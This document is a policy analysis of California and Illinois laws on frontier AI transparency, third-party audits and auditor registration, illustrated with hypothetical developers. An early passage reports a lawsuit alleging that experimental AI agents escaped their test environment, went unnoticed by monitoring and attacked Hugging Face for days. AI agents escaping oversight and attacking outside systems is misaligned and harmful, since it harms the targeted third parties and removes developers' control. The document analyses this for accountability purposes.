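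The fullest review of SB 53 so far is the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which calls the law "a critical first step". *Trust but Verify* says California still faces basic choices about how to apply the law, including how detailed frameworks should be, and will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Singer and Cuéllar both worked on the California Report, so they are partly reviewing their own "trust but verify" approach, which makes their call for better means of verification more telling.

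In mid-November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the conduct of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), as the state's Attorney General announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). According to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and that it had missed or ignored signs over the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment. OpenAI has said that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

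The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint could still rely on SB 53, because an unfair-competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute. The state alleges that a developer's safety practices did not match what it told the public. SB 53 prohibits false statements of this kind if they concern catastrophic risk or the company's framework.

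The case also shows how much the state may depend on the developer for information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigators. SB 53's duty to report incidents might not have helped. An incident that kills or injures nobody generally has to be reported only if it causes damage on a catastrophic scale, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. A serious break-in at another company can meet neither condition.

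### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of SB 53's design start from what Singer and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in methods that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. They would let companies design their own safety practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and use that evidence to write better rules later. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also defends the law's limited scope, but adds that its value will depend on how the state carries it out and whether the definition of "frontier" is kept up to date.

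This argument for flexibility is stronger against SB 1047 than against the audit requirement that California dropped from SB 53 in 2025. SB 1047's auditors would have had to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. The SB 53 audits, which would have begun in 2030, would only have checked whether a developer followed its own protocol, which it could rewrite whenever the science changed.

The other main objection was that there were too few competent auditors. Commenters on a draft of the California Report pointed to an immature evaluation industry, a lack of evaluation standards, and evaluators' difficulty getting access to models. These were real problems in 2025, and the privacy committee accepted them. The shortage justified a delay, but it was a weak reason not to require audits at all. The committee had already addressed it by putting off the first audit until 2030, and it argued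 that governments should help create markets that serve the public when private demand is too weak. An audit requirement would also have solved part of the access problem, because developers would have had to hand over their records.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without robust third-party verification, California may enforce the law only against fairly egregious violations. It quotes the California Report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient".

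The OpenAI case fits this worry, since the company that was attacked raised the alarm. But it is one case, the allegations are unproven, and an annual audit might not have prevented the attack. An auditor who visited the previous autumn would not have seen what the agents did in July, but could have checked whether the monitoring that OpenAI described to the public existed and worked. ARI's criticism is strongest for failures such as a skipped test or a monitoring system that nobody watches, which may harm no one for years and leave no trace in public documents.

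The "evidence first" case has its own weakness. Lawmakers may well learn a good deal about AI risks from SB 53, but they will learn little about outside assessment, because a developer can cover the subject in one sentence. In 2025, legislators cut questions about how long evaluators had with a model, whether they were independent and what the developer stopped them from saying. A state would want those answers before deciding whether to require audits.

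## Illinois's SB 315: the first required audit of frontier developers

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, making Illinois the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that, apart from the audit, the act is very similar to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It requires the same frontier AI framework and the same transparency report on each new model.

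The bill passed the Senate 52–5 on 21 May and the House 110–0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). In committee, senators had argued about the audit. The Republican leader, John Curran, complained on 13 May that nothing in the bill would "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that amendments the following week clarified who may audit, what an audit should include and how developers can protect their secrets. The amendments also moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and the Secure AI Project, a non-profit, had asked for changes. Curran later became a co-sponsor.

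### Hiring the auditor

Alder, a hypothetical large frontier developer that earns $2 billion a year, must start hiring auditors on 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to start.

Alder's duty under Illinois law to publish and follow a framework begins on the same day. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, does not specify what period an audit must cover or when the auditor must finish. If Alder signed a contract in October 2028, the public might not see a report until well into 2029. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. Alder would not have to publish the results, so it could fix any problems privately.

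The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has contracted with such specialists before could qualify without any on its permanent staff. The competence requirement probably excludes Curran's neighbour, but no state body checks an auditor's credentials in advance.

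Alder pays the auditor, as audited companies usually do, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the findings. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, though the act does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract does. The act also does not limit how many years the same firm can audit the same developer.

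### What the auditor examines

Law firms disagree about the scope of the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the act as a whole, and so did the California committee that summarised the bill. The enacted text is narrower. It requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10, and DLA Piper reads it that way too. Under section 10, a large frontier developer must:

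- publish and follow a framework, keep it up to date, and publish a transparency report on each new model, much as under SB 53;
- send the emergency management agency summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its framework.

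Other sections of the act require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, file a yearly disclosure statement and protect whistleblowers. The audit does not have to cover any of these. Alder's framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor will probably look at some incidents, but does not have to check whether Alder reported them within 72 hours.

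The act does not require the auditor to test the model. It grants access to "materials" and does not mention experiments. If Alder's framework promises that its staff will measure how much a model helps with biological weapons, the auditor can read the test plan, the results and the approval, but does not have to repeat the test. Accountants would call this attestation. The law firm Cooley writes that AI audits involve verifying the "actual effectiveness" of measures against risk. An auditor could agree to do that, but the act does not require it.

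The ban on false statements brings the auditor closer to assessing safety itself. If Alder states on its website that a model poses no serious biological risk, but its unpublished tests suggest otherwise, the auditor can compare the two. As under SB 53, an honest and reasonable mistake would not count against Alder.

The auditor must also assess Alder's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge of carrying out the framework and given them real power. The act does not define "internal controls", but Latham & Watkins suggest they could include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight and written procedures for reporting serious incidents to senior managers. A good auditor would ask whether the safety officer had ever delayed a release and what happened afterwards.

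### What the auditor may see and take away

Alder must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. It can impose security rules to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These rules may require the auditor to read documents on Alder's premises, limit copying and note-taking, and require confidentiality.

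These limits are understandable, because a detailed record of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack is itself dangerous. But they could also weaken the audit. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that every mature assurance profession comes to rely on documentation that another professional can reproduce. If Alder's auditor reads the biology results in a locked room and leaves without notes, nobody can easily check the auditor's conclusion later.

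The act does not say how strict the rules can be. An auditor could refuse the job if the rules stopped it from keeping a proper record, arguing that it could not then follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Latham & Watkins advises developers to write the rules into the auditor's contract well in advance, which means the two sides may agree on them before the auditor knows which documents matter most.

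As in California, the whistleblower protections do not clearly extend to an outside assessor's staff.

### The report and who can read it

The auditor's report must contain:

1. a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10;
2. any material deviations, the explanation and rationale for each, and recommendations for better compliance;
3. the detailed assessment of internal controls;
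4. a list of the people who worked on the audit;
5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among those people;
6. the audit's methodology and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The vetoed SB 1047 did not list the staff, conflicts and methodology among the contents of its audit report. These details should help a reader tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, for example by showing whether the auditor read test records or only interviewed managers. But like SB 1047, the Illinois act does not specify whether the auditor must give reasonable or limited assurance. It also does not define substantial compliance, so two careful firms could examine the same lapse and reach different conclusions.

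Within 30 days of receiving the report, Alder must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may redact on the same grounds as under SB 53, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must keep the full report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

The enacted text also requires developers to give the redacted report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, though Cooley writes only that they must provide "the audit report." Officials can ask for access to the report, but developers may make the same redactions. DLA Piper finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full version. The act does exempt unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through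 an investigation.

This is a weakness. If the auditor found a serious flaw in the security around Alder's model, Alder would have good reason to hide the details from the public, but the officials who enforce the act might not be able to read them either. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have demanded the full report.

### What follows from a bad report

A bad report does not stop Alder from releasing a model, and the act does not require Alder to adopt the auditor's recommendations. But Alder violates the act if it fails to follow its own framework, and the report must describe any material failure. In effect, Alder must pay for evidence that the state can use against it and publish most of that evidence. Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators".

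Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. These depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply whether a developer skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or fails to report a critical safety incident. For Alder, $3 million is 0.15% of its $2 billion annual revenue, so it may worry more about how customers would react to a published failure. The act sets no penalty for auditors who do their work badly.

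### A demanding framework and a weak one

A second invented developer, Birch, has a model as capable as Alder's. The two companies have made very different promises.

In its framework, Alder commits to having two outside laboratories test each new model before release. Each laboratory is to spend four weeks measuring how much the model helps a novice make a biological weapon. In June 2028, one laboratory is fully booked. The other finds nothing alarming, and Alder releases the model without the second test.

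In its framework, Birch commits to having a group of employees discuss catastrophic risk before each release and a vice-president approve their conclusion. The act also requires Birch to describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so Birch sets a threshold that no current model could meet, which is designing and building a biological weapon without human help. It covers the other required subjects just as thinly. The group meets for an afternoon, the vice-president signs, and Birch releases the model.

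Alder's auditor finds one set of laboratory results where the framework promised two. The auditor would almost certainly have to report a material deviation and include Alder's explanation, and might conclude that Alder had not substantially complied. Alder must publish the finding, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million. Birch's auditor finds the minutes of the meeting and the vice-president's signature. If the rest of Birch's paperwork is in order, the auditor can report full compliance.

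Alder gets the worse report even though outsiders tested its model for four weeks and no outsiders tested Birch's. Anyone who ranked the models' safety by these reports would probably get the order wrong.

Under SB 315, the auditor judges whether a developer did what the act and its own framework require, but not whether the measures in that framework are good enough to keep the risk low. Readers who want to assess the measures have to read the framework, which is public, and judge for themselves.

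Birch cannot describe itself however it likes, though. If it advertised "rigorous biological testing", its auditor would have grounds to report a false statement.

The bigger worry is that Alder will learn to promise less. Its lawyers could suggest promising tests by only one laboratory next year, or just "appropriate external input". SB 53 creates the same temptation, but a required audit makes it stronger because someone is now likely to notice a broken promise. As under SB 53, Alder could also have dropped the second laboratory from its framework just before the June release and announced the change afterwards. The auditor would then have found no missing test.

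Vague promises cause a similar problem. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) observes that several developers' frameworks contain statements such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor cannot meaningfully check. The audit provision that California dropped from SB 53 would have required the auditor to identify where a protocol was too unclear to assess. Illinois does not require the auditor's report to include this.

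There is still a good case for starting with compliance. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that measures of AI safety remain contested, so an auditor would have no agreed standard for judging adequacy. Checking whether a promised test took place is much easier, and Alder's missing test might never have been discovered without an audit. The centre wants other states to go further and set substantive standards for frameworks. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted by Schweikert, also supports the bill but worries that "relatively modest baseline accountability standards" could become the long-term norm.

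### When a federal law can stand in for the act

Illinois lets a developer meet its duties by complying with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document. The emergency management agency must first designate the federal rule on its website. To qualify, the rule must:

- set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter, though the reports need not go to Illinois;
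- aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways;
- require independent audits, on substantially equivalent or stricter terms, of the developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting.

Alder would then declare to the agency that it intended to follow the federal rule. As long as Alder followed that rule, Illinois would treat it as complying with the state act to the same extent, and Alder could avoid paying for two audits of the same work. If Alder broke the federal rule, it would also violate the Illinois act.

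The federal audit has to cover incident reporting, even though Illinois's own audit does not. The agency might not insist on an exact match, since the clause requires only substantial equivalence.

A voluntary federal scheme would not meet Illinois's conditions. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Latham & Watkins thinks a later federal framework could meet the conditions if it added audits, incident reporting and risk assessment. The draft Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors, is a more obvious candidate, but Congress would have to pass it.

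Illinois chose to include the equivalence clause, which would not protect the act if Congress or a court overrode state AI laws. The Trump administration has urged Congress to override them, and an earlier order from Trump told the federal attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them. In June 2026, however, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no indication that the White House had yet challenged one in court.

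### Are there enough auditors?

The main objection to the audit was that nobody could carry it out. NetChoice, a technology trade association, told a House committee on 26 May that there were no recognised standards for auditing frontier AI safety, no certified auditors and no established methods. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argues that developers would have to commission audits that nobody had defined or was qualified to do, or face penalties of up to $3 million. NetChoice asked legislators either to remove the audit requirement or to study whether the necessary auditors and standards could exist before imposing it. The House passed the bill unanimously the next day. Virginia has since passed a law similar to the second option, which requires officials to evaluate whether it is feasible to use independent verification organisations, a proposed type of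 specialist AI auditor.

NetChoice is right that nobody certifies these auditors, and the act does not create a body to do so. The act requires only that an auditor be competent and financially independent, so audits can still take place, though the lack of certification makes a poor one more likely.

The claim about standards is only partly right. No settled standard defines what makes a frontier model safe, but accountants already have general assurance standards such as ISAE 3000, and the criterion for this audit comes from section 10 and the developer's own framework. An auditor can use these to establish that Alder skipped a laboratory test. They are less useful for deciding whether one skipped test amounts to a failure of substantial compliance, or whether a safety chief has enough power. Ninia Linero of TechNet, another trade group, told senators that auditors would have to make "highly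 subjective determinations", which seems fair on these two points.

Other parts of the testimony do not apply to the enacted law. NetChoice attacked two provisions that are not in the act: a ban on deploying models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and a category of child safety risk. SB 1047's auditors would have faced a similar question about what is unreasonable when they judged whether a developer took reasonable care, but Illinois's auditors will not. The $3 million figure is also the maximum for repeat violations. A developer that failed to find an auditor in the first year would risk at most $1 million, and the attorney general could decide not to sue if it had made a serious effort.

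The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which supports the law, argues that developers, regulators and auditors have enough time to prepare before 2028, and that the law itself will encourage firms to develop the expertise. The first audit duty begins almost 18 months after the governor's signature. That is a reasonable amount of time to train a team, but it may be too short to settle what a good frontier AI audit looks like. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would both have to hire auditors, supported the bill, so they seem to have thought the audits feasible.

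The firms most likely to do the audits each meet part of the act's requirements. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, quoted in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, says it is widely expected that developers could use the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). He also thinks they might turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of smaller research organisations that includes METR, Transluce and AVERI. Latham & Watkins expect few qualified candidates in the short term, because traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. They suggest that firms that already audit cybersecurity or algorithms might be able to adapt in time.

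Malackowski and Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company and so have an interest in the market, see the same gap. They expect accounting firms to hire technical staff easily enough but to struggle to fit that expertise into their audit methods. They are more doubtful about the evaluation laboratories, many of which have research relationships with developers. They call these relationships "the one arrangement the statute forbids", but the act forbids financial interests, and an unpaid research partnership may not be one.

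The number of audits should be small, because a company needs an auditor only if it earns more than $500 million a year. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. A company above the threshold can afford lawyers, but Kudon argues that $500 million will come to seem a modest sum as the industry grows, and he may be right. From 2027 the emergency management agency will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, so audit firms can identify potential clients.

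An accounting firm working with outside specialists is probably the most likely arrangement for 2028, and the act's wording on competence allows it. The firms will still need to agree on how much evidence is enough. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the emergency management agency could issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. Without that guidance, each developer will work out the standard with the firm it pays.

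## California's SB 813 and AB 1405: rules for auditors without a duty to be audited

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI assessors. Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, has a state agency decide which assessors have enough expertise to receive a state designation. Assembly Bill 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors and regulates how they work. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an assessor or auditor. Illinois, by contrast, had required an audit two months earlier but provided for no official check of auditors' credentials.

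California's approach of setting rules for auditors before requiring audits makes some sense given how its earlier audit bills had fared. In a 2025 letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups complained that AI auditors lacked comprehensive standards and recognised credentials, much as NetChoice later did in Illinois. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded from this letter that the main obstacle to required audits was the lack of rules on who may audit and how, which implies that those rules have to come first.

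### How an assessor becomes an IVO

Under the enacted text of SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO is an AI auditor that the agency has recognised as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant:

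- can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable metrics;
- has staff or contractors with enough technical expertise;
- manages its conflicts of interest, which includes refusing any payment that depends on the result;
- does not depend on the assessed company for its operations or management, and reaches its conclusions free of that company's control.

The company under assessment can still pay the IVO, at reasonable market rates.

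The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of six kinds of failure: departures from appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest that impair independence, inadequate records, conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence, and cybersecurity lapses. None of these automatically leads to suspension. Cybersecurity is included because an IVO may hold test records that would be dangerous if stolen.

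The agency reviews existing safety standards and convenes working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It does not have to write its own standard. Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and any changes to its funding or governance, but it does not have to report what it found at any company.

SB 813 states that no one has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California. It does not reserve any work for IVOs or set a deadline for designating the first one. The designation is a mark of quality, so its value will depend on whether customers or insurers ask for it or later laws require it.

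### The registry and the independence rules

AB 1405 has more force because, from 1 January 2029, it bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405*, this means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs "for compliance with state law".

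SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a firm that checks their compliance would probably need to register. A laboratory that tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon probably would not, because it examines the model and not the controls around it. The registry therefore covers audits much better than it covers independent testing.

Registration mostly requires disclosure. An auditor gives its contact details, its certifications, the California laws it audits under, a description of up to 500 words and an operating procedure that lists the standards it applies. It does not have to pass an examination or show minimum experience. The website must state that registration is not an endorsement.

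The agency sets an annual fee, which cannot exceed the reasonable costs of running the scheme. The agency estimated that running it under an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000. An accounting firm could afford that, but a small research group might not be able to.

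Once registered, an auditor must follow rules of conduct that are more specific than those in Illinois:

1. It cannot audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count.
2. It cannot evaluate its own work, such as a safety process it designed for the developer.
3. Its staff cannot seek or accept a job with the developer while they are working on the audit.
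4. It cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
5. Its team must together have the knowledge the audit requires, including any specialised expertise.

The second rule may matter most for AI because few people understand frontier safety, and developers often hire them as advisers. Under this rule, a firm that helped write a developer's test for biological risk could not later audit that test.

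The third rule was stricter in an earlier version of AB 1405, which would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after finishing the audit. The enacted law lets an auditor apply for a job there within days of signing off the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company has a reason to be lenient.

The auditor's report must cover the scope and results of the audit, any deficiencies and reasonable ways to fix them, and whether the company followed its internal safety protocols. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the evidence or access. This usefully adds to the Illinois approach, because an auditor would have to disclose any such gap caused by a developer's security rules. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited company, and it does not require the company to publish the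 report or send it to the state.

The law also prohibits registered auditors from silencing or punishing employees who report the auditor's own violations. But neither this law nor SB 53 protects an auditor's employee who reports wrongdoing by the developer.

### The partial exemption for accountants

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must register like other auditors, but they can follow their profession's rules in place of AB 1405's requirements on independence and the contents of reports. They must comply with California's accountancy law and with the code of conduct and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Their reports must still address the subject matter that AB 1405 requires. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the matter to the state's Board of Accountancy.

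This avoids subjecting one firm to two sets of independence rules, and the accountants' rules are much older and better tested. But the Big Four accounting firms are among the firms most likely to audit frontier developers. If they take most of that work, California's rules for AI auditors will apply mainly to smaller firms and research organisations.

### The audit duty California did create

One day after signing the two laws, Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which does require AI audits, though of child safety on companion chatbots rather than frontier safety. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, operators that let children use these chatbots must obtain an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if that is later, and another every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

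Adam's Law shows how other laws can rely on AB 1405. Legislators wrote two versions of the audit section in Adam's Law, a shorter one to apply if AB 1405 took effect by January 2027 and a longer one to apply if it did not. The shorter version, which should now apply, leaves out the rules on auditors' independence because AB 1405 supplies them. A future law requiring audits of frontier developers could leave them out too.

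The longer version would also have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury and expressly banned fees that depend on the findings. AB 1405 does neither, although its general rule on financial interests would probably cover such fees.

### Three designs for SB 813

The original version of SB 813 would have given developers strong protection from lawsuits in return for submitting to private certification. Legislators removed that protection in stages.

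| | March 2025 | June 2026 | Enacted, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates the assessors | Attorney general | Business and Consumer Services Agency | Government Operations Agency |
| Who sets the standards | Each assessor, in its own plan | A state commission, at two levels | No new state standards; the agency reviews existing ones |
| What the assessors do | Certify that developers took "heightened care" | Judge whether a system substantially exceeds legal requirements | Assess risks by methods they propose to the agency |
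| Effect on an injury lawsuit | Certification is a defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct | None at first; the July amendments made an audit relevant evidence | An audit is relevant evidence |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that April, describes the bill's March version. The attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), each with a plan for auditing developers and for dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. If a model certified by an MRO injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been an affirmative defence, so a defendant who proved it would win even if the plaintiff proved negligence. Lawyers call this kind of protection a safe harbour, and the law firm Pillsbury described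 the bill's version as a "certification shield".

At the April hearing, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had been careful until the injured person produced evidence of carelessness. Someone suing for negligence normally has to produce such evidence anyway, so the presumption might have decided few cases.

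SB 813 stalled in 2025. The version that reached the Senate floor in January 2026 would have a new state commission designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) to certify AI models. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses did not list liability protection among the bill's provisions, although the accompanying cost estimate still mentioned the liability presumption.

By June the commission's role had expanded to publishing "minimum compliance standards", for judging whether a system met California law, and "advanced safety standards", for judging whether it went substantially further. To meet an advanced standard, a system would have needed a level of risk appropriate to its purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the severity of the possible harm. Illinois auditors do not have to judge whether a system's level of risk is appropriate.

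The Assembly committee's analysis lists two main objections to the June design. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven commissioners could know enough to set standards for fields as different as healthcare and transport. TechNet feared that California's definition of exceeding the law would conflict with other states' definitions. The committee suggested giving the commission more staff or having working groups draft the standards. Before the final vote, legislators removed the commission and both levels of standards but kept the working groups.

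This answered the Chamber's point about expertise, but it also means the state will no longer define what makes a system better than the minimum. Two IVOs could use different methods and reach different verdicts on the same model, and the public would have no official standard for comparing them.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create a separate set of rules for California while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills.

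### The case for protecting certified developers

The idea behind the bill appeared in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), in which Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the outcomes they want from AI and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Competition would push the regulators to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would supervise the regulators.

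Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, proposes a model similar to Clark and Hadfield's, but voluntary rather than compulsory. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets safety outcomes, competing licensed organisations check whether AI systems meet them, and companies "opt in" to gain a trusted signal and "legal clarity". A voluntary market has to give companies a reason to join, and the original SB 813 offered them protection from lawsuits.

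There is a reasonable argument for that exchange. Developers cannot know in advance what a jury will consider reasonable care for a technology this new. A certificate would have given them some certainty, and in return they would have had to take more care than the law demands. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios in *Bill spotlight* (2025) that certification would not remove all risk but would create "a system of less risk than the industry standard". If he was right, fewer people would be injured, but those who were would find it harder to win compensation.

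Supporters also argued that private experts could keep up with the technology better than legislators. When the bill passed in 2026, Freedman said in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that the model avoids "freezing a single test into law". This is a good argument for letting assessors update their methods, as the enacted law does, but it does not show that developers need a shield from lawsuits, which the law does not include.

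The argument about incentives has held up better. In January 2026, when the bill no longer appeared to offer legal protection, TechNet complained that it "lacks clear incentives". TechNet was not asking for that protection to be restored, since it had opposed the earlier version too, but it was right that SB 813 now offers developers little beyond a respected label.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped devise the IVO model, has suggested a similar exchange at the national level. He called a federal liability standard shielding developers from most lawsuits the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to unite behind in *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, an article that Sen. Jerry McNerney's office reposted.

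### The Senate committee's objections

The Senate Judiciary Committee supported having independent experts evaluate developers but objected to the March version's "near total immunity". It thought that public trust might be a sufficient reward for certification.

The defence would have protected everyone who used a certified system, as well as its developer. The committee imagined a company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer, because neither had intended the death. The company might also avoid investigating the problems, because its findings could help to show intent.

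The committee also described SB 1047 as a floor for safety and SB 813 as a ceiling, because under SB 813 developers would do just enough to keep their certificates. This criticism is somewhat overstated, because the defence applied only if the certificate was valid at the time of the injury, and the MRO had to withdraw it from models that no longer met its requirements. A watchful MRO could therefore have kept developers careful.

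But MROs would have had little reason to be watchful. Developers would have chosen among them, and the committee expected MROs to lower their standards to win business. If an MRO's certification was too lax, the public would have suffered the harm, while the MRO risked only losing its designation. Clark and Hadfield's proposal faces the same problem and depends on the government noticing when a private regulator fails.

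SB 813 gave the government few ways to check whether an MRO was independent. The attorney general had to judge an MRO's independence from the AI industry without a set threshold, and could not modify the MRO's plan. Although the bill was meant to stop developers from assessing their own work, it would have had each MRO review its own board, resources and funding every year and report the results to the attorney general.

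Fathom, the bill's sponsor, also hoped to become an MRO. It told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified. The bill required the attorney general to designate at least one, and a coalition of consumer and children's groups doubted whether any organisation "other than perhaps the sponsor" could meet the requirements. Fathom would thus have helped to write the rules for a market in which it expected few rivals, selling certificates that the law had made valuable. This does not show that Fathom would have certified carelessly, but it was a good reason to want the state to check the certifiers' independence.

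The enacted law deals with much of this. The agency sets the criteria for independence, does not have to designate any IVOs, and can consider conflicts of interest when deciding whether to suspend one. An IVO's approval is also less valuable, because it no longer blocks a lawsuit.

### What an audit does in a lawsuit

Under the enacted SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This applies to audits by any auditor, not just an IVO. Failing to comply with such a standard does not by itself make anyone liable.

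Suppose a chatbot built by Alder, the hypothetical developer in the Illinois example, gives a homeowner dangerous instructions for rewiring a socket. The house burns down and the owner sues for negligence.

Under the March 2025 bill, Alder would have won if an MRO had certified the chatbot and Alder had not intended the harm. Under the April amendment, the court would have presumed that Alder was careful, but the owner could have rebutted that with emails in which Alder's engineers discussed the same fault. Under the enacted law, Alder can tell the jury about its audit, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. If the audit covered only catastrophic risk, it should count for little in a case about faulty wiring.

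The clause probably changes less than it seems to. The Consumer Attorneys of California told the Senate committee in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards. SB 813 mainly removes doubt about whether courts can consider an audit.

An audit can also count against the developer. Suppose an auditor reported to Alder in March that its filter for dangerous instructions often failed, and proposed a repair. If Alder had done nothing before the fire in June, the report would be strong evidence that it knew of the danger and could have reduced it. Such evidence is likely to exist under AB 1405, because the auditor must describe each deficiency and suitable remedies in the report and keep it for at least ten years. The homeowner would still have to obtain the report through the court, since Alder does not have to publish it.

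Adam's Law is more explicit about how the state may use audit reports. The attorney general can demand a child safety audit report for cause, with reasonable redactions for trade secrets and privacy. The report stays confidential, but the attorney general may use it for enforcement.

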